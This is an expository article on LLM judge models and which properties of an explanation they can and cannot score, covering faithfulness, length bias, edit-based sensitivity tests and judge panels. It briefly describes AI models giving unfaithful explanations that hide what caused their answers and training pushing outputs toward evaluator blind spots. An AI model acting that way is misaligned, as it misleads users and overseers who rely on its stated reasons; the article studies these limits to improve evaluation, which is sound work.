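# Which properties of an explanation a judge model can score and which it cannot

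## Judge models and the properties an explanation can have

A judge model is a language model that rates or compares texts that other models wrote. Developers turned to judge models because older grading methods work poorly for open-ended writing. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation against a reference text, need someone to write the reference first. A language model can apply a description of quality in ordinary words to as many texts as the developer can pay for.

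In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) write the usual judge-model setup as a function, ŷ = J(*x*, *C*). Here *x* is the text under evaluation, *C* is its context (such as the user's question, a list of criteria or a source document) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge works only from *x*, *C* and what it learned in training. It cannot open a file, run a program or look up a paper, although some newer systems can. Judging is reference-free when *C* contains neither a correct answer nor an example of a good explanation to compare against. Judges often score explanations this way because even a question with one right answer can have many good explanations.

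In the simplest form of judging, the model gives a single rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the model scores a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and then one integer. Because that integer covers all three qualities, a developer who gets a 7 cannot tell which of them lowered the score. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. In a rubric check, the judge goes through a list of weighted criteria one by one instead of rating its overall impression. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a rubric that OpenAI proposed for finding political bias in ChatGPT, in which the judge flags features such as personal political opinions or lopsided coverage, then assigns a bias score. Even a detailed rubric leaves some discretion, because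 in a borderline case the judge still has to settle on one reading of the criterion.

Developers use the scores to compare models and to filter data. *FineInstructions* (2026), a project that recasts training text as pairs of instructions and answers, used a small judge (3.8 billion parameters) to score the pairs and kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5. Developers also use the scores as rewards in training. In one baseline in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini grades the response to a prompt, and a linear formula turns the grade into a reward. A model whose scores are used to select another model's outputs or to train that model is called a reward model. Blind spots probably do more harm in a reward model than in a judge used for a leaderboard, because training pushes outputs towards whatever looks good to the evaluator. *When Your AIs Deceive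 You* (2024) proved this for human evaluators who observe only part of what a system did.

### One explanation, seven properties

Take an invented case. A user tells an assistant that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that they had a stomach ulcer two years ago. Their knee hurts. They ask whether they can take ibuprofen, and add that a doctor once said no. The assistant replies:

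> No. Warfarin slows clotting, and ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed. Taking them together therefore raises the risk of a serious bleed, so you should avoid ibuprofen. A 2014 randomised trial confirmed this.

Two other facts don't appear in the reply. First, the trial exists, but it compared two starting doses of warfarin, and nobody in it took ibuprofen. Second, the doctor's remark decided the answer. Without that remark in the user's message, the same assistant says that a few days of ibuprofen would be fine.

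| Property | What it asks | The warfarin reply | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the language well formed and readable? | Yes | The text alone |
| Coherence | Do the sentences hang together as one line of thought? | Yes | The text alone |
| Step validity | Does each step follow from what comes before it? | Yes | The text with the question |
| Completeness | Does it state everything it ought to state? | No, it leaves out the ulcer | The text with the supplied material and a standard |
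| Factual correctness | Are its claims true of the world? | Yes, for the medical claims | The world |
| Source support | Does the cited source exist and say what it is cited for? | No, the trial tested something else | The source |
| Faithfulness | Does it report what caused the answer? | No, the doctor's remark did | The model that wrote it |

Coherence and step validity are easy to confuse. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call a step valid if it follows from earlier ones. Their example of incoherence is a solution that contains the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" without first explaining where 42 came from. The solution is incoherent even if the number is right and a reader could work out its origin. They also note that coherence is more subjective than validity. Two groups of annotators disagreed over whether an explanation needs to state that an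 object contains its own parts.

Valid reasoning can still reach a dangerous conclusion if a premise is false. Suppose the assistant had reasoned that ibuprofen helps blood to clot, that warfarin slows clotting, and that ibuprofen therefore partly offsets the warfarin. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but the first premise is false. A judge of validity has to assess only whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and leave the premises to a separate fact check. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the steps by machine where possible, as in arithmetic or formal proof, and treats a judge with a rubric as a fallback that gives weaker evidence.

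To score completeness, a judge model needs a standard for what the explanation should include, as well as the text itself. The ulcer is a simple case because the user mentioned it and it is another reason to avoid ibuprofen. Whether the reply should also have named a safer painkiller depends on the explanation's purpose, which often nobody has written down.

The reply's text alone can't show whether its main claim, that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, is true. The cohort study *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 patients on oral anticoagulants, the class that includes warfarin, with 3,177 matched patients who were also prescribed a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, the class that includes ibuprofen. Major bleeding occurred at 2.77 times the rate in the second group (95% confidence interval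 1.84 to 4.19). This supports the reply's claim, although the study is observational and covers whole classes of drugs. A judge model with no exposure to such evidence would have to rate the claim's accuracy on other grounds.

Whether a judge can score source support depends on what the developer puts into *C*. If *C* includes the text of the trial, the judge only has to compare two documents; otherwise it must rely on what it retained from training, or guess. The reply's last sentence is also a false statement about the world, but the way to fix it is to fetch the trial and read it, which is a good reason to treat citations separately from other facts.

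Faithfulness can conflict with completeness. If the assistant had added the ulcer as a second reason, its explanation would have been more complete as medical advice but no more faithful, because the ulcer did not affect the answer either. Without the doctor's remark, the assistant approved ibuprofen even though the message still mentioned the ulcer.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers use "faithful" to mean different things, so a judge's "faithfulness" score means little unless the reader knows which meaning applies. In summarisation and translation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both senses and uses the second. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges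 of step-by-step reasoning, instead calls a chain of reasoning faithful when each step follows (step validity) and no essential step is missing (completeness). Agreement with a source already has a name, source support, so "faithfulness" is best kept for whether an explanation reflects what caused the answer.

A citation can be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) considers systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, such a system answers Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the system took the answer from the document. The system may instead have produced the answer from its training and then found a matching document.

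*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for a further contrast, between faithfulness and plausibility. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper gives the example of a court that receives a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the court may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

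Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation's usefulness doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

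Their argument concerns human raters, but it also applies to a judge model that reads the same explanation with the same information. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. As Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which may measure different aspects of it. The comparison in the warfarin case, with and without the doctor's remark, is one such test. It requires access to the assistant, which a judge that only reads texts does not have.

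### What the text cannot reveal

A second assistant could receive the same message and write the same reply, word for word. If we delete the doctor's remark from the message, this assistant still advises against ibuprofen, but if we delete the warfarin and the ulcer, it says yes. The danger of bleeding affected its answer, so its explanation is faithful. A judge that reads the two replies has the same *x* and the same *C* both times, so it must give both the same score, apart from random variation unrelated to the difference between the assistants.

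Suppose such a judge reads a hundred of these identical replies, and seventy come from assistants that the doctor's remark had swayed. A judge that calls every reply unfaithful is right seventy times, which only matches the base rate, and it identifies none of the thirty faithful replies. Yet no judge, however capable, can expect to be right more often.

Real explanations differ in their wording, which gives a judge slightly more evidence. Replies that mention the doctor may be faithful more often than replies that ignore the remark, in which case a judge could beat chance by scoring the mention higher. But it would be scoring a correlate of faithfulness, and the correlation is specific to the assistants and questions being judged. A new assistant might politely mention every remark, whether or not it affected the answer.

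Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ground the limit in a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal can recover a distinction that the signal does not carry. Adding more judges does not get round it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no cascade of checkers working from the same evidence can decide more reliably than the best single decision from that evidence. Write *F* for whether the property holds, *Z* for the evidence, and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells about another. Then

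*I*(*F*; verdicts) ≤ *I*(*F*; *Z*).

In the theorem, *F* is the correctness of an answer, but the same reasoning applies to any property. A panel of five judges may average out their individual noise, but it cannot exceed the upper bound on the right.

*Z* includes what a judge learned in training, which is why the ceiling differs between properties. A judge's training data may well have covered the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, and a panel of models with different training may have learned more between them than any one model did. The training data is less likely to have covered the 2014 trial. No training text records what influenced this assistant on this occasion, so at best a judge has information about how such assistants tend to behave, which is again a base rate.

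Researchers often measure how well a score tracks a property with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the score ranks a random good case above a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three faithful explanations 9, 7 and 6, and two unfaithful ones 8 and 5. The faithful explanation scores higher in four of the six possible pairs (9 against 8, and each of 9, 7 and 6 against 5), so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank bad cases above good ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that gave every faithful explanation a 9 and every unfaithful one an 8 would have an AUROC of 1, even though both scores are high. If every faithful explanation had an unfaithful counterpart with the same text and context,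 the two groups would receive the same spread of scores and any judge would have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Absent or overlooked

A judge can also misjudge a property even when its input contains the information needed to assess it. The user's message mentions the ulcer, so a judge that gives the warfarin reply full marks for completeness has overlooked it. Similarly, a judge may lack the skill to find a flaw deep in a long proof, but a better judge could find it from the same text. If the information is missing from the input, a better judge can't make up for it.

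Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested the difference by running the same judges with and without the material that an output had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it saw only this reply, which is understandable, since a careful assistant should decline to guess when it lacks the information. It flagged the reply at once when it was also given the passages, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

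They then ran three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the extra spending brought almost no gain in accuracy when the document was missing. Three judges are too few to establish a ceiling, as the paper notes, but the pattern is what one would expect if the judges lacked the information they needed. On some long documents, however, supplying the source hardly helped. Balanced accuracy on one summarisation task rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use the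 evidence it was given.

If the judge lacks information it needs, the remedy is to add the source to *C*, give the judge a search tool or, for faithfulness, run experiments on the model that wrote the explanation. If the judge has the information but overlooks it, the remedy is a better judge or a prompt that directs it to the right place. Using the wrong remedy can do harm. Before scoring any errors, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lies. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence lay wholly outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay wholly in the output. The second figure deserves less weight because translations out of English account for some of the fall, and the overall trend weakens without them.

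There is also direct evidence that judges can hold information that their verdicts do not reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the same judges, and it predicted the human label correctly 84.6% of the time.

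That figure overstates the judges' ability, because the better answer in these pairs tends to be the shorter one, and always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. So a good part of the failure arose because the judges' verdicts did not reflect information they had computed. The probe shows that this information was available inside the judges, but not that they used it to reach a verdict.

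The gap nearly disappears on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs, where the probe scored 54.8% and the verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, scored 54.5%. The judges may not have computed which answer was better, or they may have represented it in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A probe on the judge certainly could not tell the faithful warfarin reply from the unfaithful one, because the two replies are identical inputs and produce identical activations.

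## How to test whether a judge measures a property

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings of the same texts. High agreement shows that the judge and the raters favour the same texts, but not that they do so for the same reason. If raters tend to prefer long answers, a judge that only counted words would agree with them fairly often, whatever property it was told to score.

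Raters tend to prefer long answers. In the human votes behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react when their instructions are reworded, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Longer answers may well be better because they have room for more content, but even then we can't tell from the ratings whether a judge noticed the extra content or only the extra length.

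### Matching the labels without reading for content

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how well such shortcuts predict the labels in public benchmarks that developers use to validate judges. They trained simple classifiers to predict which of two responses a benchmark marks as better, using surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Short strings of characters carry some content, so style may not explain all of the improvement over guessing.

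RewardBench tried to control for length by limiting how long the preferred responses could be, but this reversed the length bias instead of removing it. In the released data, the preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. A rule based on length scores closer to chance on RM-Bench because RM-Bench includes every pair in three styles.

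When judges give single ratings, they can also do no better than a baseline that never reads the answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included such baselines. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, constant ratings matched the human label exactly 60.0% of the time, while three LLM judges matched it 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. On a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, a baseline that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge's score differed significantly from that.

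Chen and colleagues propose reporting a benchmark's *validation power*, which is human readers' agreement with its labels minus that of the best surface-only classifier. If people match the labels 80% of the time and the classifier matches them 67% of the time, only 13 points are left to distinguish a judge that scores content from one that scores surface features.

Reliability statistics that need no labels do not show whether a judge measures a property. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed a standard one, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, for a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. It mostly reflected how varied the test answers were. In simulations, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing the answers while the judge's error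 rate stayed the same.

### Invariance and sensitivity

A more direct test is to edit a text and see whether the verdict responds as it should. Chen and colleagues use two kinds of edit. If an edit leaves the property unchanged, the judge should keep its verdict; if a small edit changes the property, the judge should change its verdict too. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *T*(*x*) the text after an edit *T*. The judge's invariance *S* and sensitivity *R* are

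*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*T*(*x*))], over edits that preserve the property,

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*T*(*x*))], over edits that change it.

How an edit should affect a judge's score depends on the property being scored. More formal wording should affect a verdict on tone but not on whether a claim is justified. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives the example of adding relevant detail that a summary had left out, which should lower the score for concision and raise the score for coverage.

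A developer needs both numbers because a useless judge can score perfectly on one of them. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity (*S* = 1, *R* = 0), and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse (*S* = 0, *R* = 1). Averaging the two numbers gives both judges 0.5, the same as a judge that responds correctly to half of each kind of edit. A harmonic mean would give both useless judges zero, but it could not distinguish a steady judge that overlooks most real changes (*S* = 0.9, *R* = 0.3) from an erratic judge that catches most of them (*S* = 0.3, *R* = 0.9).

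There are precedents for measuring sensitivity in judges, although Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both edits that should flip a judge's verdict and edits that should not. Ludwick and Hsiao describe FBI, a 2024 benchmark of 2,400 altered cases in 22 categories, all checked by hand. Chen and colleagues add the pair of measurements on the same judges, with people deciding which edits matter.

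### One claim, four edits

Their test property is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They distinguish two ways of overclaiming. A *scope* edit makes the claim cover more cases, for instance by widening the population or replacing "some" with "all". A *strength* edit keeps the same cases but makes the claim more definite, for instance by deleting "may".

The cohort study of bleeding was observational, and every patient in it took an anticoagulant. A cautious summary would be "Adding an anti-inflammatory drug may raise the risk of major bleeding in patients on anticoagulants." Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 5 how well a claim keeps to this evidence, and the developer sets a pass mark. The grades below are invented.

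| Version of the claim | Should the verdict change? | Grade | Pass mark 3 | Pass mark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Clauses reordered | No | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| More formal wording | No | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| "in all patients" (scope) | Yes | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| "raises" for "may raise" (strength) | Yes | 3 | Pass | Fail |

With a pass mark of 3, the judge keeps its verdict after both harmless edits (*S* = 1) but catches only one of the two overclaims (*R* = 0.5). With a pass mark of 4, it catches both overclaims (*R* = 1) but also fails the claim after the harmless edit that makes it sound more formal (*S* = 0.5). The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so comparing two judges' sensitivity is meaningless if one judge's pass mark makes its verdict change more easily than the other's. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade, set the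 pass mark themselves and compared the judges at pass marks where *S* was at least 0.90.

### What seven judges noticed

One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and models from still other families served as judges. Three annotators then read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit counted only if the majority agreed with its intended effect and the annotators had agreed with each other often enough on edits of that type. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

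It mattered that people decided which edits counted. In an earlier version, an edit counted only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim, and the model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. It described each change but treated it as unimportant. A test built that way would have kept only the edits whose effect on the claim a model can already detect.

Across the seven judges, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319. The judges rarely reacted to harmless edits, but missed about two thirds of the edits that turned a justified claim into an overclaim. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive (*R* = 0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the least (*R* = 0.093).

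| Edit | Kind | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
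| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 2.9% |

Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. The gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189) was positive for all seven judges, although it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Length does not seem to explain the gap. The judges gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences, and scope edits tended to lengthen a sentence, which should have made them harder to catch. The two groups do overlap, since the judges noticed a missing condition more often than a wider population. The safest finding is that removing "may" from a claim changed the judges' verdict only about one time in five.

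The judge reads the altered words, so if it also has the evidence, it has what it needs to detect the edit. A better judge or a more specific prompt could therefore catch the edits it missed. All seven judges were small or low-cost models, so the labs' strongest models might do considerably better.

The invariance score *S*, 0.945, does not cover changes in length, the surface feature most clearly shown to sway ratings. The researchers had planned two kinds of harmless edit that lengthen a sentence, but they left both out of *S* because their annotators could not agree that the edits were harmless. Some of the early padding, such as "as is well known", did add a claim. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changes the claim being made about it.

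*R* counts every change of verdict, including random changes and changes in the wrong direction. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same text twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Its verdicts were much steadier because most changes in grade did not cross the pass mark, but its *R* of 0.561 can be interpreted only alongside the 8.3% of harmless edits that also changed its verdict. *R* also misses cases where a judge notices an overclaim but lowers its grade by too little to change the verdict.

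### Other properties

These figures cover only one property, overclaiming in English scientific text, and use three annotators' judgments as the reference. The paper covers four domains but does not report results for each. A judge that misses a deleted "may" could still be good at spotting a gap in an argument.

The same method works for any property that a small edit can change. For example, deleting or replacing a step in a chain of reasoning tests whether a judge detects missing or invalid steps. Ludwick and Hsiao used a model to design tests for five kinds of judge, including ones for fluency, coherence and agreement with a source. Their tests specify whether a score should rise or fall, which avoids one weakness of *R*. Four of the 11 groups of tests for coherence exposed at least one fault in the judge.

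They also compared their tests with a benchmark that has human labels. On agreement with a source, the tests ranked 11 judge models in nearly the same order as the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.852, where 1 is identical order). The *Judge Reliability Harness* tests, which use a fixed list of edits, produced a ranking with almost no correlation to the benchmark's (0.100). But one model, GPT-5.2, decided which of their tests were valid, by majority vote over three separate answers. Their tests may therefore leave out changes that this model tends to miss, just as the checking model in the other study missed strength edits.

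Properties that depend on something outside the text are harder to test. To test a judge of factual correctness, a developer can replace a true figure with a false one, but someone has to know which figure is true. Faithfulness is even harder to test, because swapping the faithful warfarin assistant for the unfaithful one changes the property but not the text the judge reads. *R* is therefore zero for every judge, apart from random variation.

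### Does a panel of judges help?

If one judge overlooks most overclaims, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. Voting works well when judges make their mistakes independently, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. It does little when they all make the same mistake. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's:

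*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which they built by giving five small open models two prompts each. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. As the panel grows, *n*<sub>eff</sub> approaches 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation no number of extra judges would bring it to five.

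Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (*n*<sub>eff</sub>). Combining stronger and weaker models raised *n*<sub>eff</sub> to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%), so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' errors.

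*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to judging step validity. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Kohli estimated that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. The panel was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. A panel can still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labels to identify the best judge.

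Different kinds of judges can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They took the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of texts. Of three LLM judges' 252 verdicts on these items, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. Taking the median verdict of several judges never did significantly better than using the most accurate single judge.

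Some of these shared "errors" may be problems with the labels. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, in which case a clearer rubric would help more than a larger panel.

None of these studies measured *S* and *R* for a panel, but Chen and colleagues predict that voting would raise invariance, by averaging out random changes of verdict, and leave sensitivity unchanged. Their results for single judges make the prediction plausible. Every judge either missed most of the deleted hedges or belonged to a group that missed most of them on average, and a majority vote cannot catch an overclaim that most of the panel has passed.

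## Fluency and coherence, and how they sway other verdicts

Fluency and coherence should be the easiest properties to judge, because a judge needs only the text to assess them. A reader can tell that the warfarin reply is well written and coherent without knowing anything about the trial it cites or the assistant that wrote it. Judges still get these properties wrong, sometimes because they overlook something in the text and sometimes because they understand the property differently from the people who supplied the labels. Good writing can also lead a judge to rate an answer higher on properties that don't depend on how well it is written, such as correctness.

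### Agreement with human raters

Much of the evidence comes from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance (whether it keeps the article's important content) and consistency (whether it avoids contradicting the article).

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models score the summaries, then compared the scores for 320 of them with the experts' median ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative when two raters disagree more than they would by chance.

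| Judge | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.419 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.106 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.532 |

The judges did reasonably well on coherence, though not as well as the experts did among themselves. They did worse than chance on fluency, as did the crowd workers (−0.39 over the full set). The rubric may partly explain this. It required text without formatting problems, but SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, which the experts seem to have ignored. A judge that followed the rubric strictly would mark down every summary. Its α would be low even if it ranked the summaries correctly, because α depends on the ratings themselves and not just their order.

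Probes trained on the same judges' internal activations reached 0.56 to 0.60 on fluency, so the activations contained information about fluency that the judges' scores did not reflect. However, the probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings, from which they also learned how generously the experts scored. The judges had no such training, so some of the improvement may come from calibration.

Other recent results are much better. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's fluency scores on 100 outputs correlated at 0.861 with human scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge with people on 1,200 texts and found sufficient agreement on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instruction. Both papers study ways of altering a model, which can produce visibly broken sentences, and these are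 easier to spot than slightly awkward ones. Also, a judge that is uniformly too harsh gets a lower α, but its correlation with human scores is unaffected.

Early results were just as mixed. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), ChatGPT's fluency scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.889 with the experts' average, against 0.843 for one of the experts. Experts still did better than ChatGPT on most comparisons. Scores for whole systems average over many summaries, which hides mistakes on single ones. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) obtained correlations of 0.41 for fluency and 0.58 for coherence from GPT-3.5, using the best overall prompt, which asked the model to write an analysis before giving its rating. When the model gave only a score, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.44.

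Some of the low fluency figures reflect judges and raters scoring different things. G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring text with GPT-4, used a fluency prompt with its own criteria and a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's raters had used a scale of 1 to 5. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) showed that this mismatch significantly lowered ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval's fluency ratings. Only one gave its judges the definition that the raters had used, and it labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

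### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

A developer can also score fluency without giving a model any instructions. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>*n*</sub>,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token as it comes. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would assign the text a perplexity of 20. Fluent text is usually more predictable, so its perplexity is lower.

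In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared perplexity with three prompts: one for a rating of overall quality, one that named the criterion, and one that gave a full rubric. On SummEval's fluency ratings, perplexity correlated with the human scores at 0.430, and all three prompts at about 0.31. Across a wider group of text-quality criteria, the correlations were 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting.

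Perplexity did much worse on criteria that involve more than sentence structure. Its correlation with ratings of how natural a reply sounds was 0.274, against 0.466 for the full rubric. On the groundedness of conversational replies, no model's perplexity scored above 0.108, while GPT-4 reached 0.365 when given only the criterion's name. The models date from 2024, and current judges may well have overtaken perplexity on fluency too. But the result raises the possibility that a judge's quality scores partly reflect how much a text resembles what the judge would have written.

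### A comparison on explanations

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people as judges of explanations for a neural network that sorted irises into two species. Each judge saw a flower's four measurements and the average measurements for each species, along with either a list of how much each measurement had pushed the network towards a species (a method called LIME), similar flowers from the network's training data, or no explanation. The judge then named the species and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The researchers drew 38 sets of answers from each model to match the number of people.

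GPT-4o, Mistral and the people all rated having no explanation significantly lower than either kind of explanation on all five scales, but this is an easy distinction to make. GPT-4o also rated the two kinds of explanation significantly differently on all five scales, and Mistral on four, while people did so on none. Understandability, the scale closest to fluency and coherence, was the only one on which the three judges' ratings did not differ significantly for either kind of explanation.

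The study's objective measure was how often each judge named the right species. People and Mistral were more accurate with some explanations than with others, and people were significantly more accurate with either explanation than with none. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though it rated the explanations far more useful than no explanation. It may have been able to classify the flowers from the measurements alone, in which case the explanations did not help it.

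The models' results look more certain than they are, because 38 answers from one model are repeated draws from a single judge and vary much less than answers from 38 people. Every explanation in the study pointed to the right species, so the ratings don't show how a judge would rate a good explanation of a wrong answer.

### How one criterion affects another

A judge that scores fluency well may still let it affect other scores. In human ratings this is called the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. Hu and colleagues found signs of it in GPT-3.5. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched people's scores for a different criterion better than people's scores for the same one, as happened with fluency and relevance. Most of its scores for the four SummEval criteria also correlated with each other much more closely than the experts' scores did.

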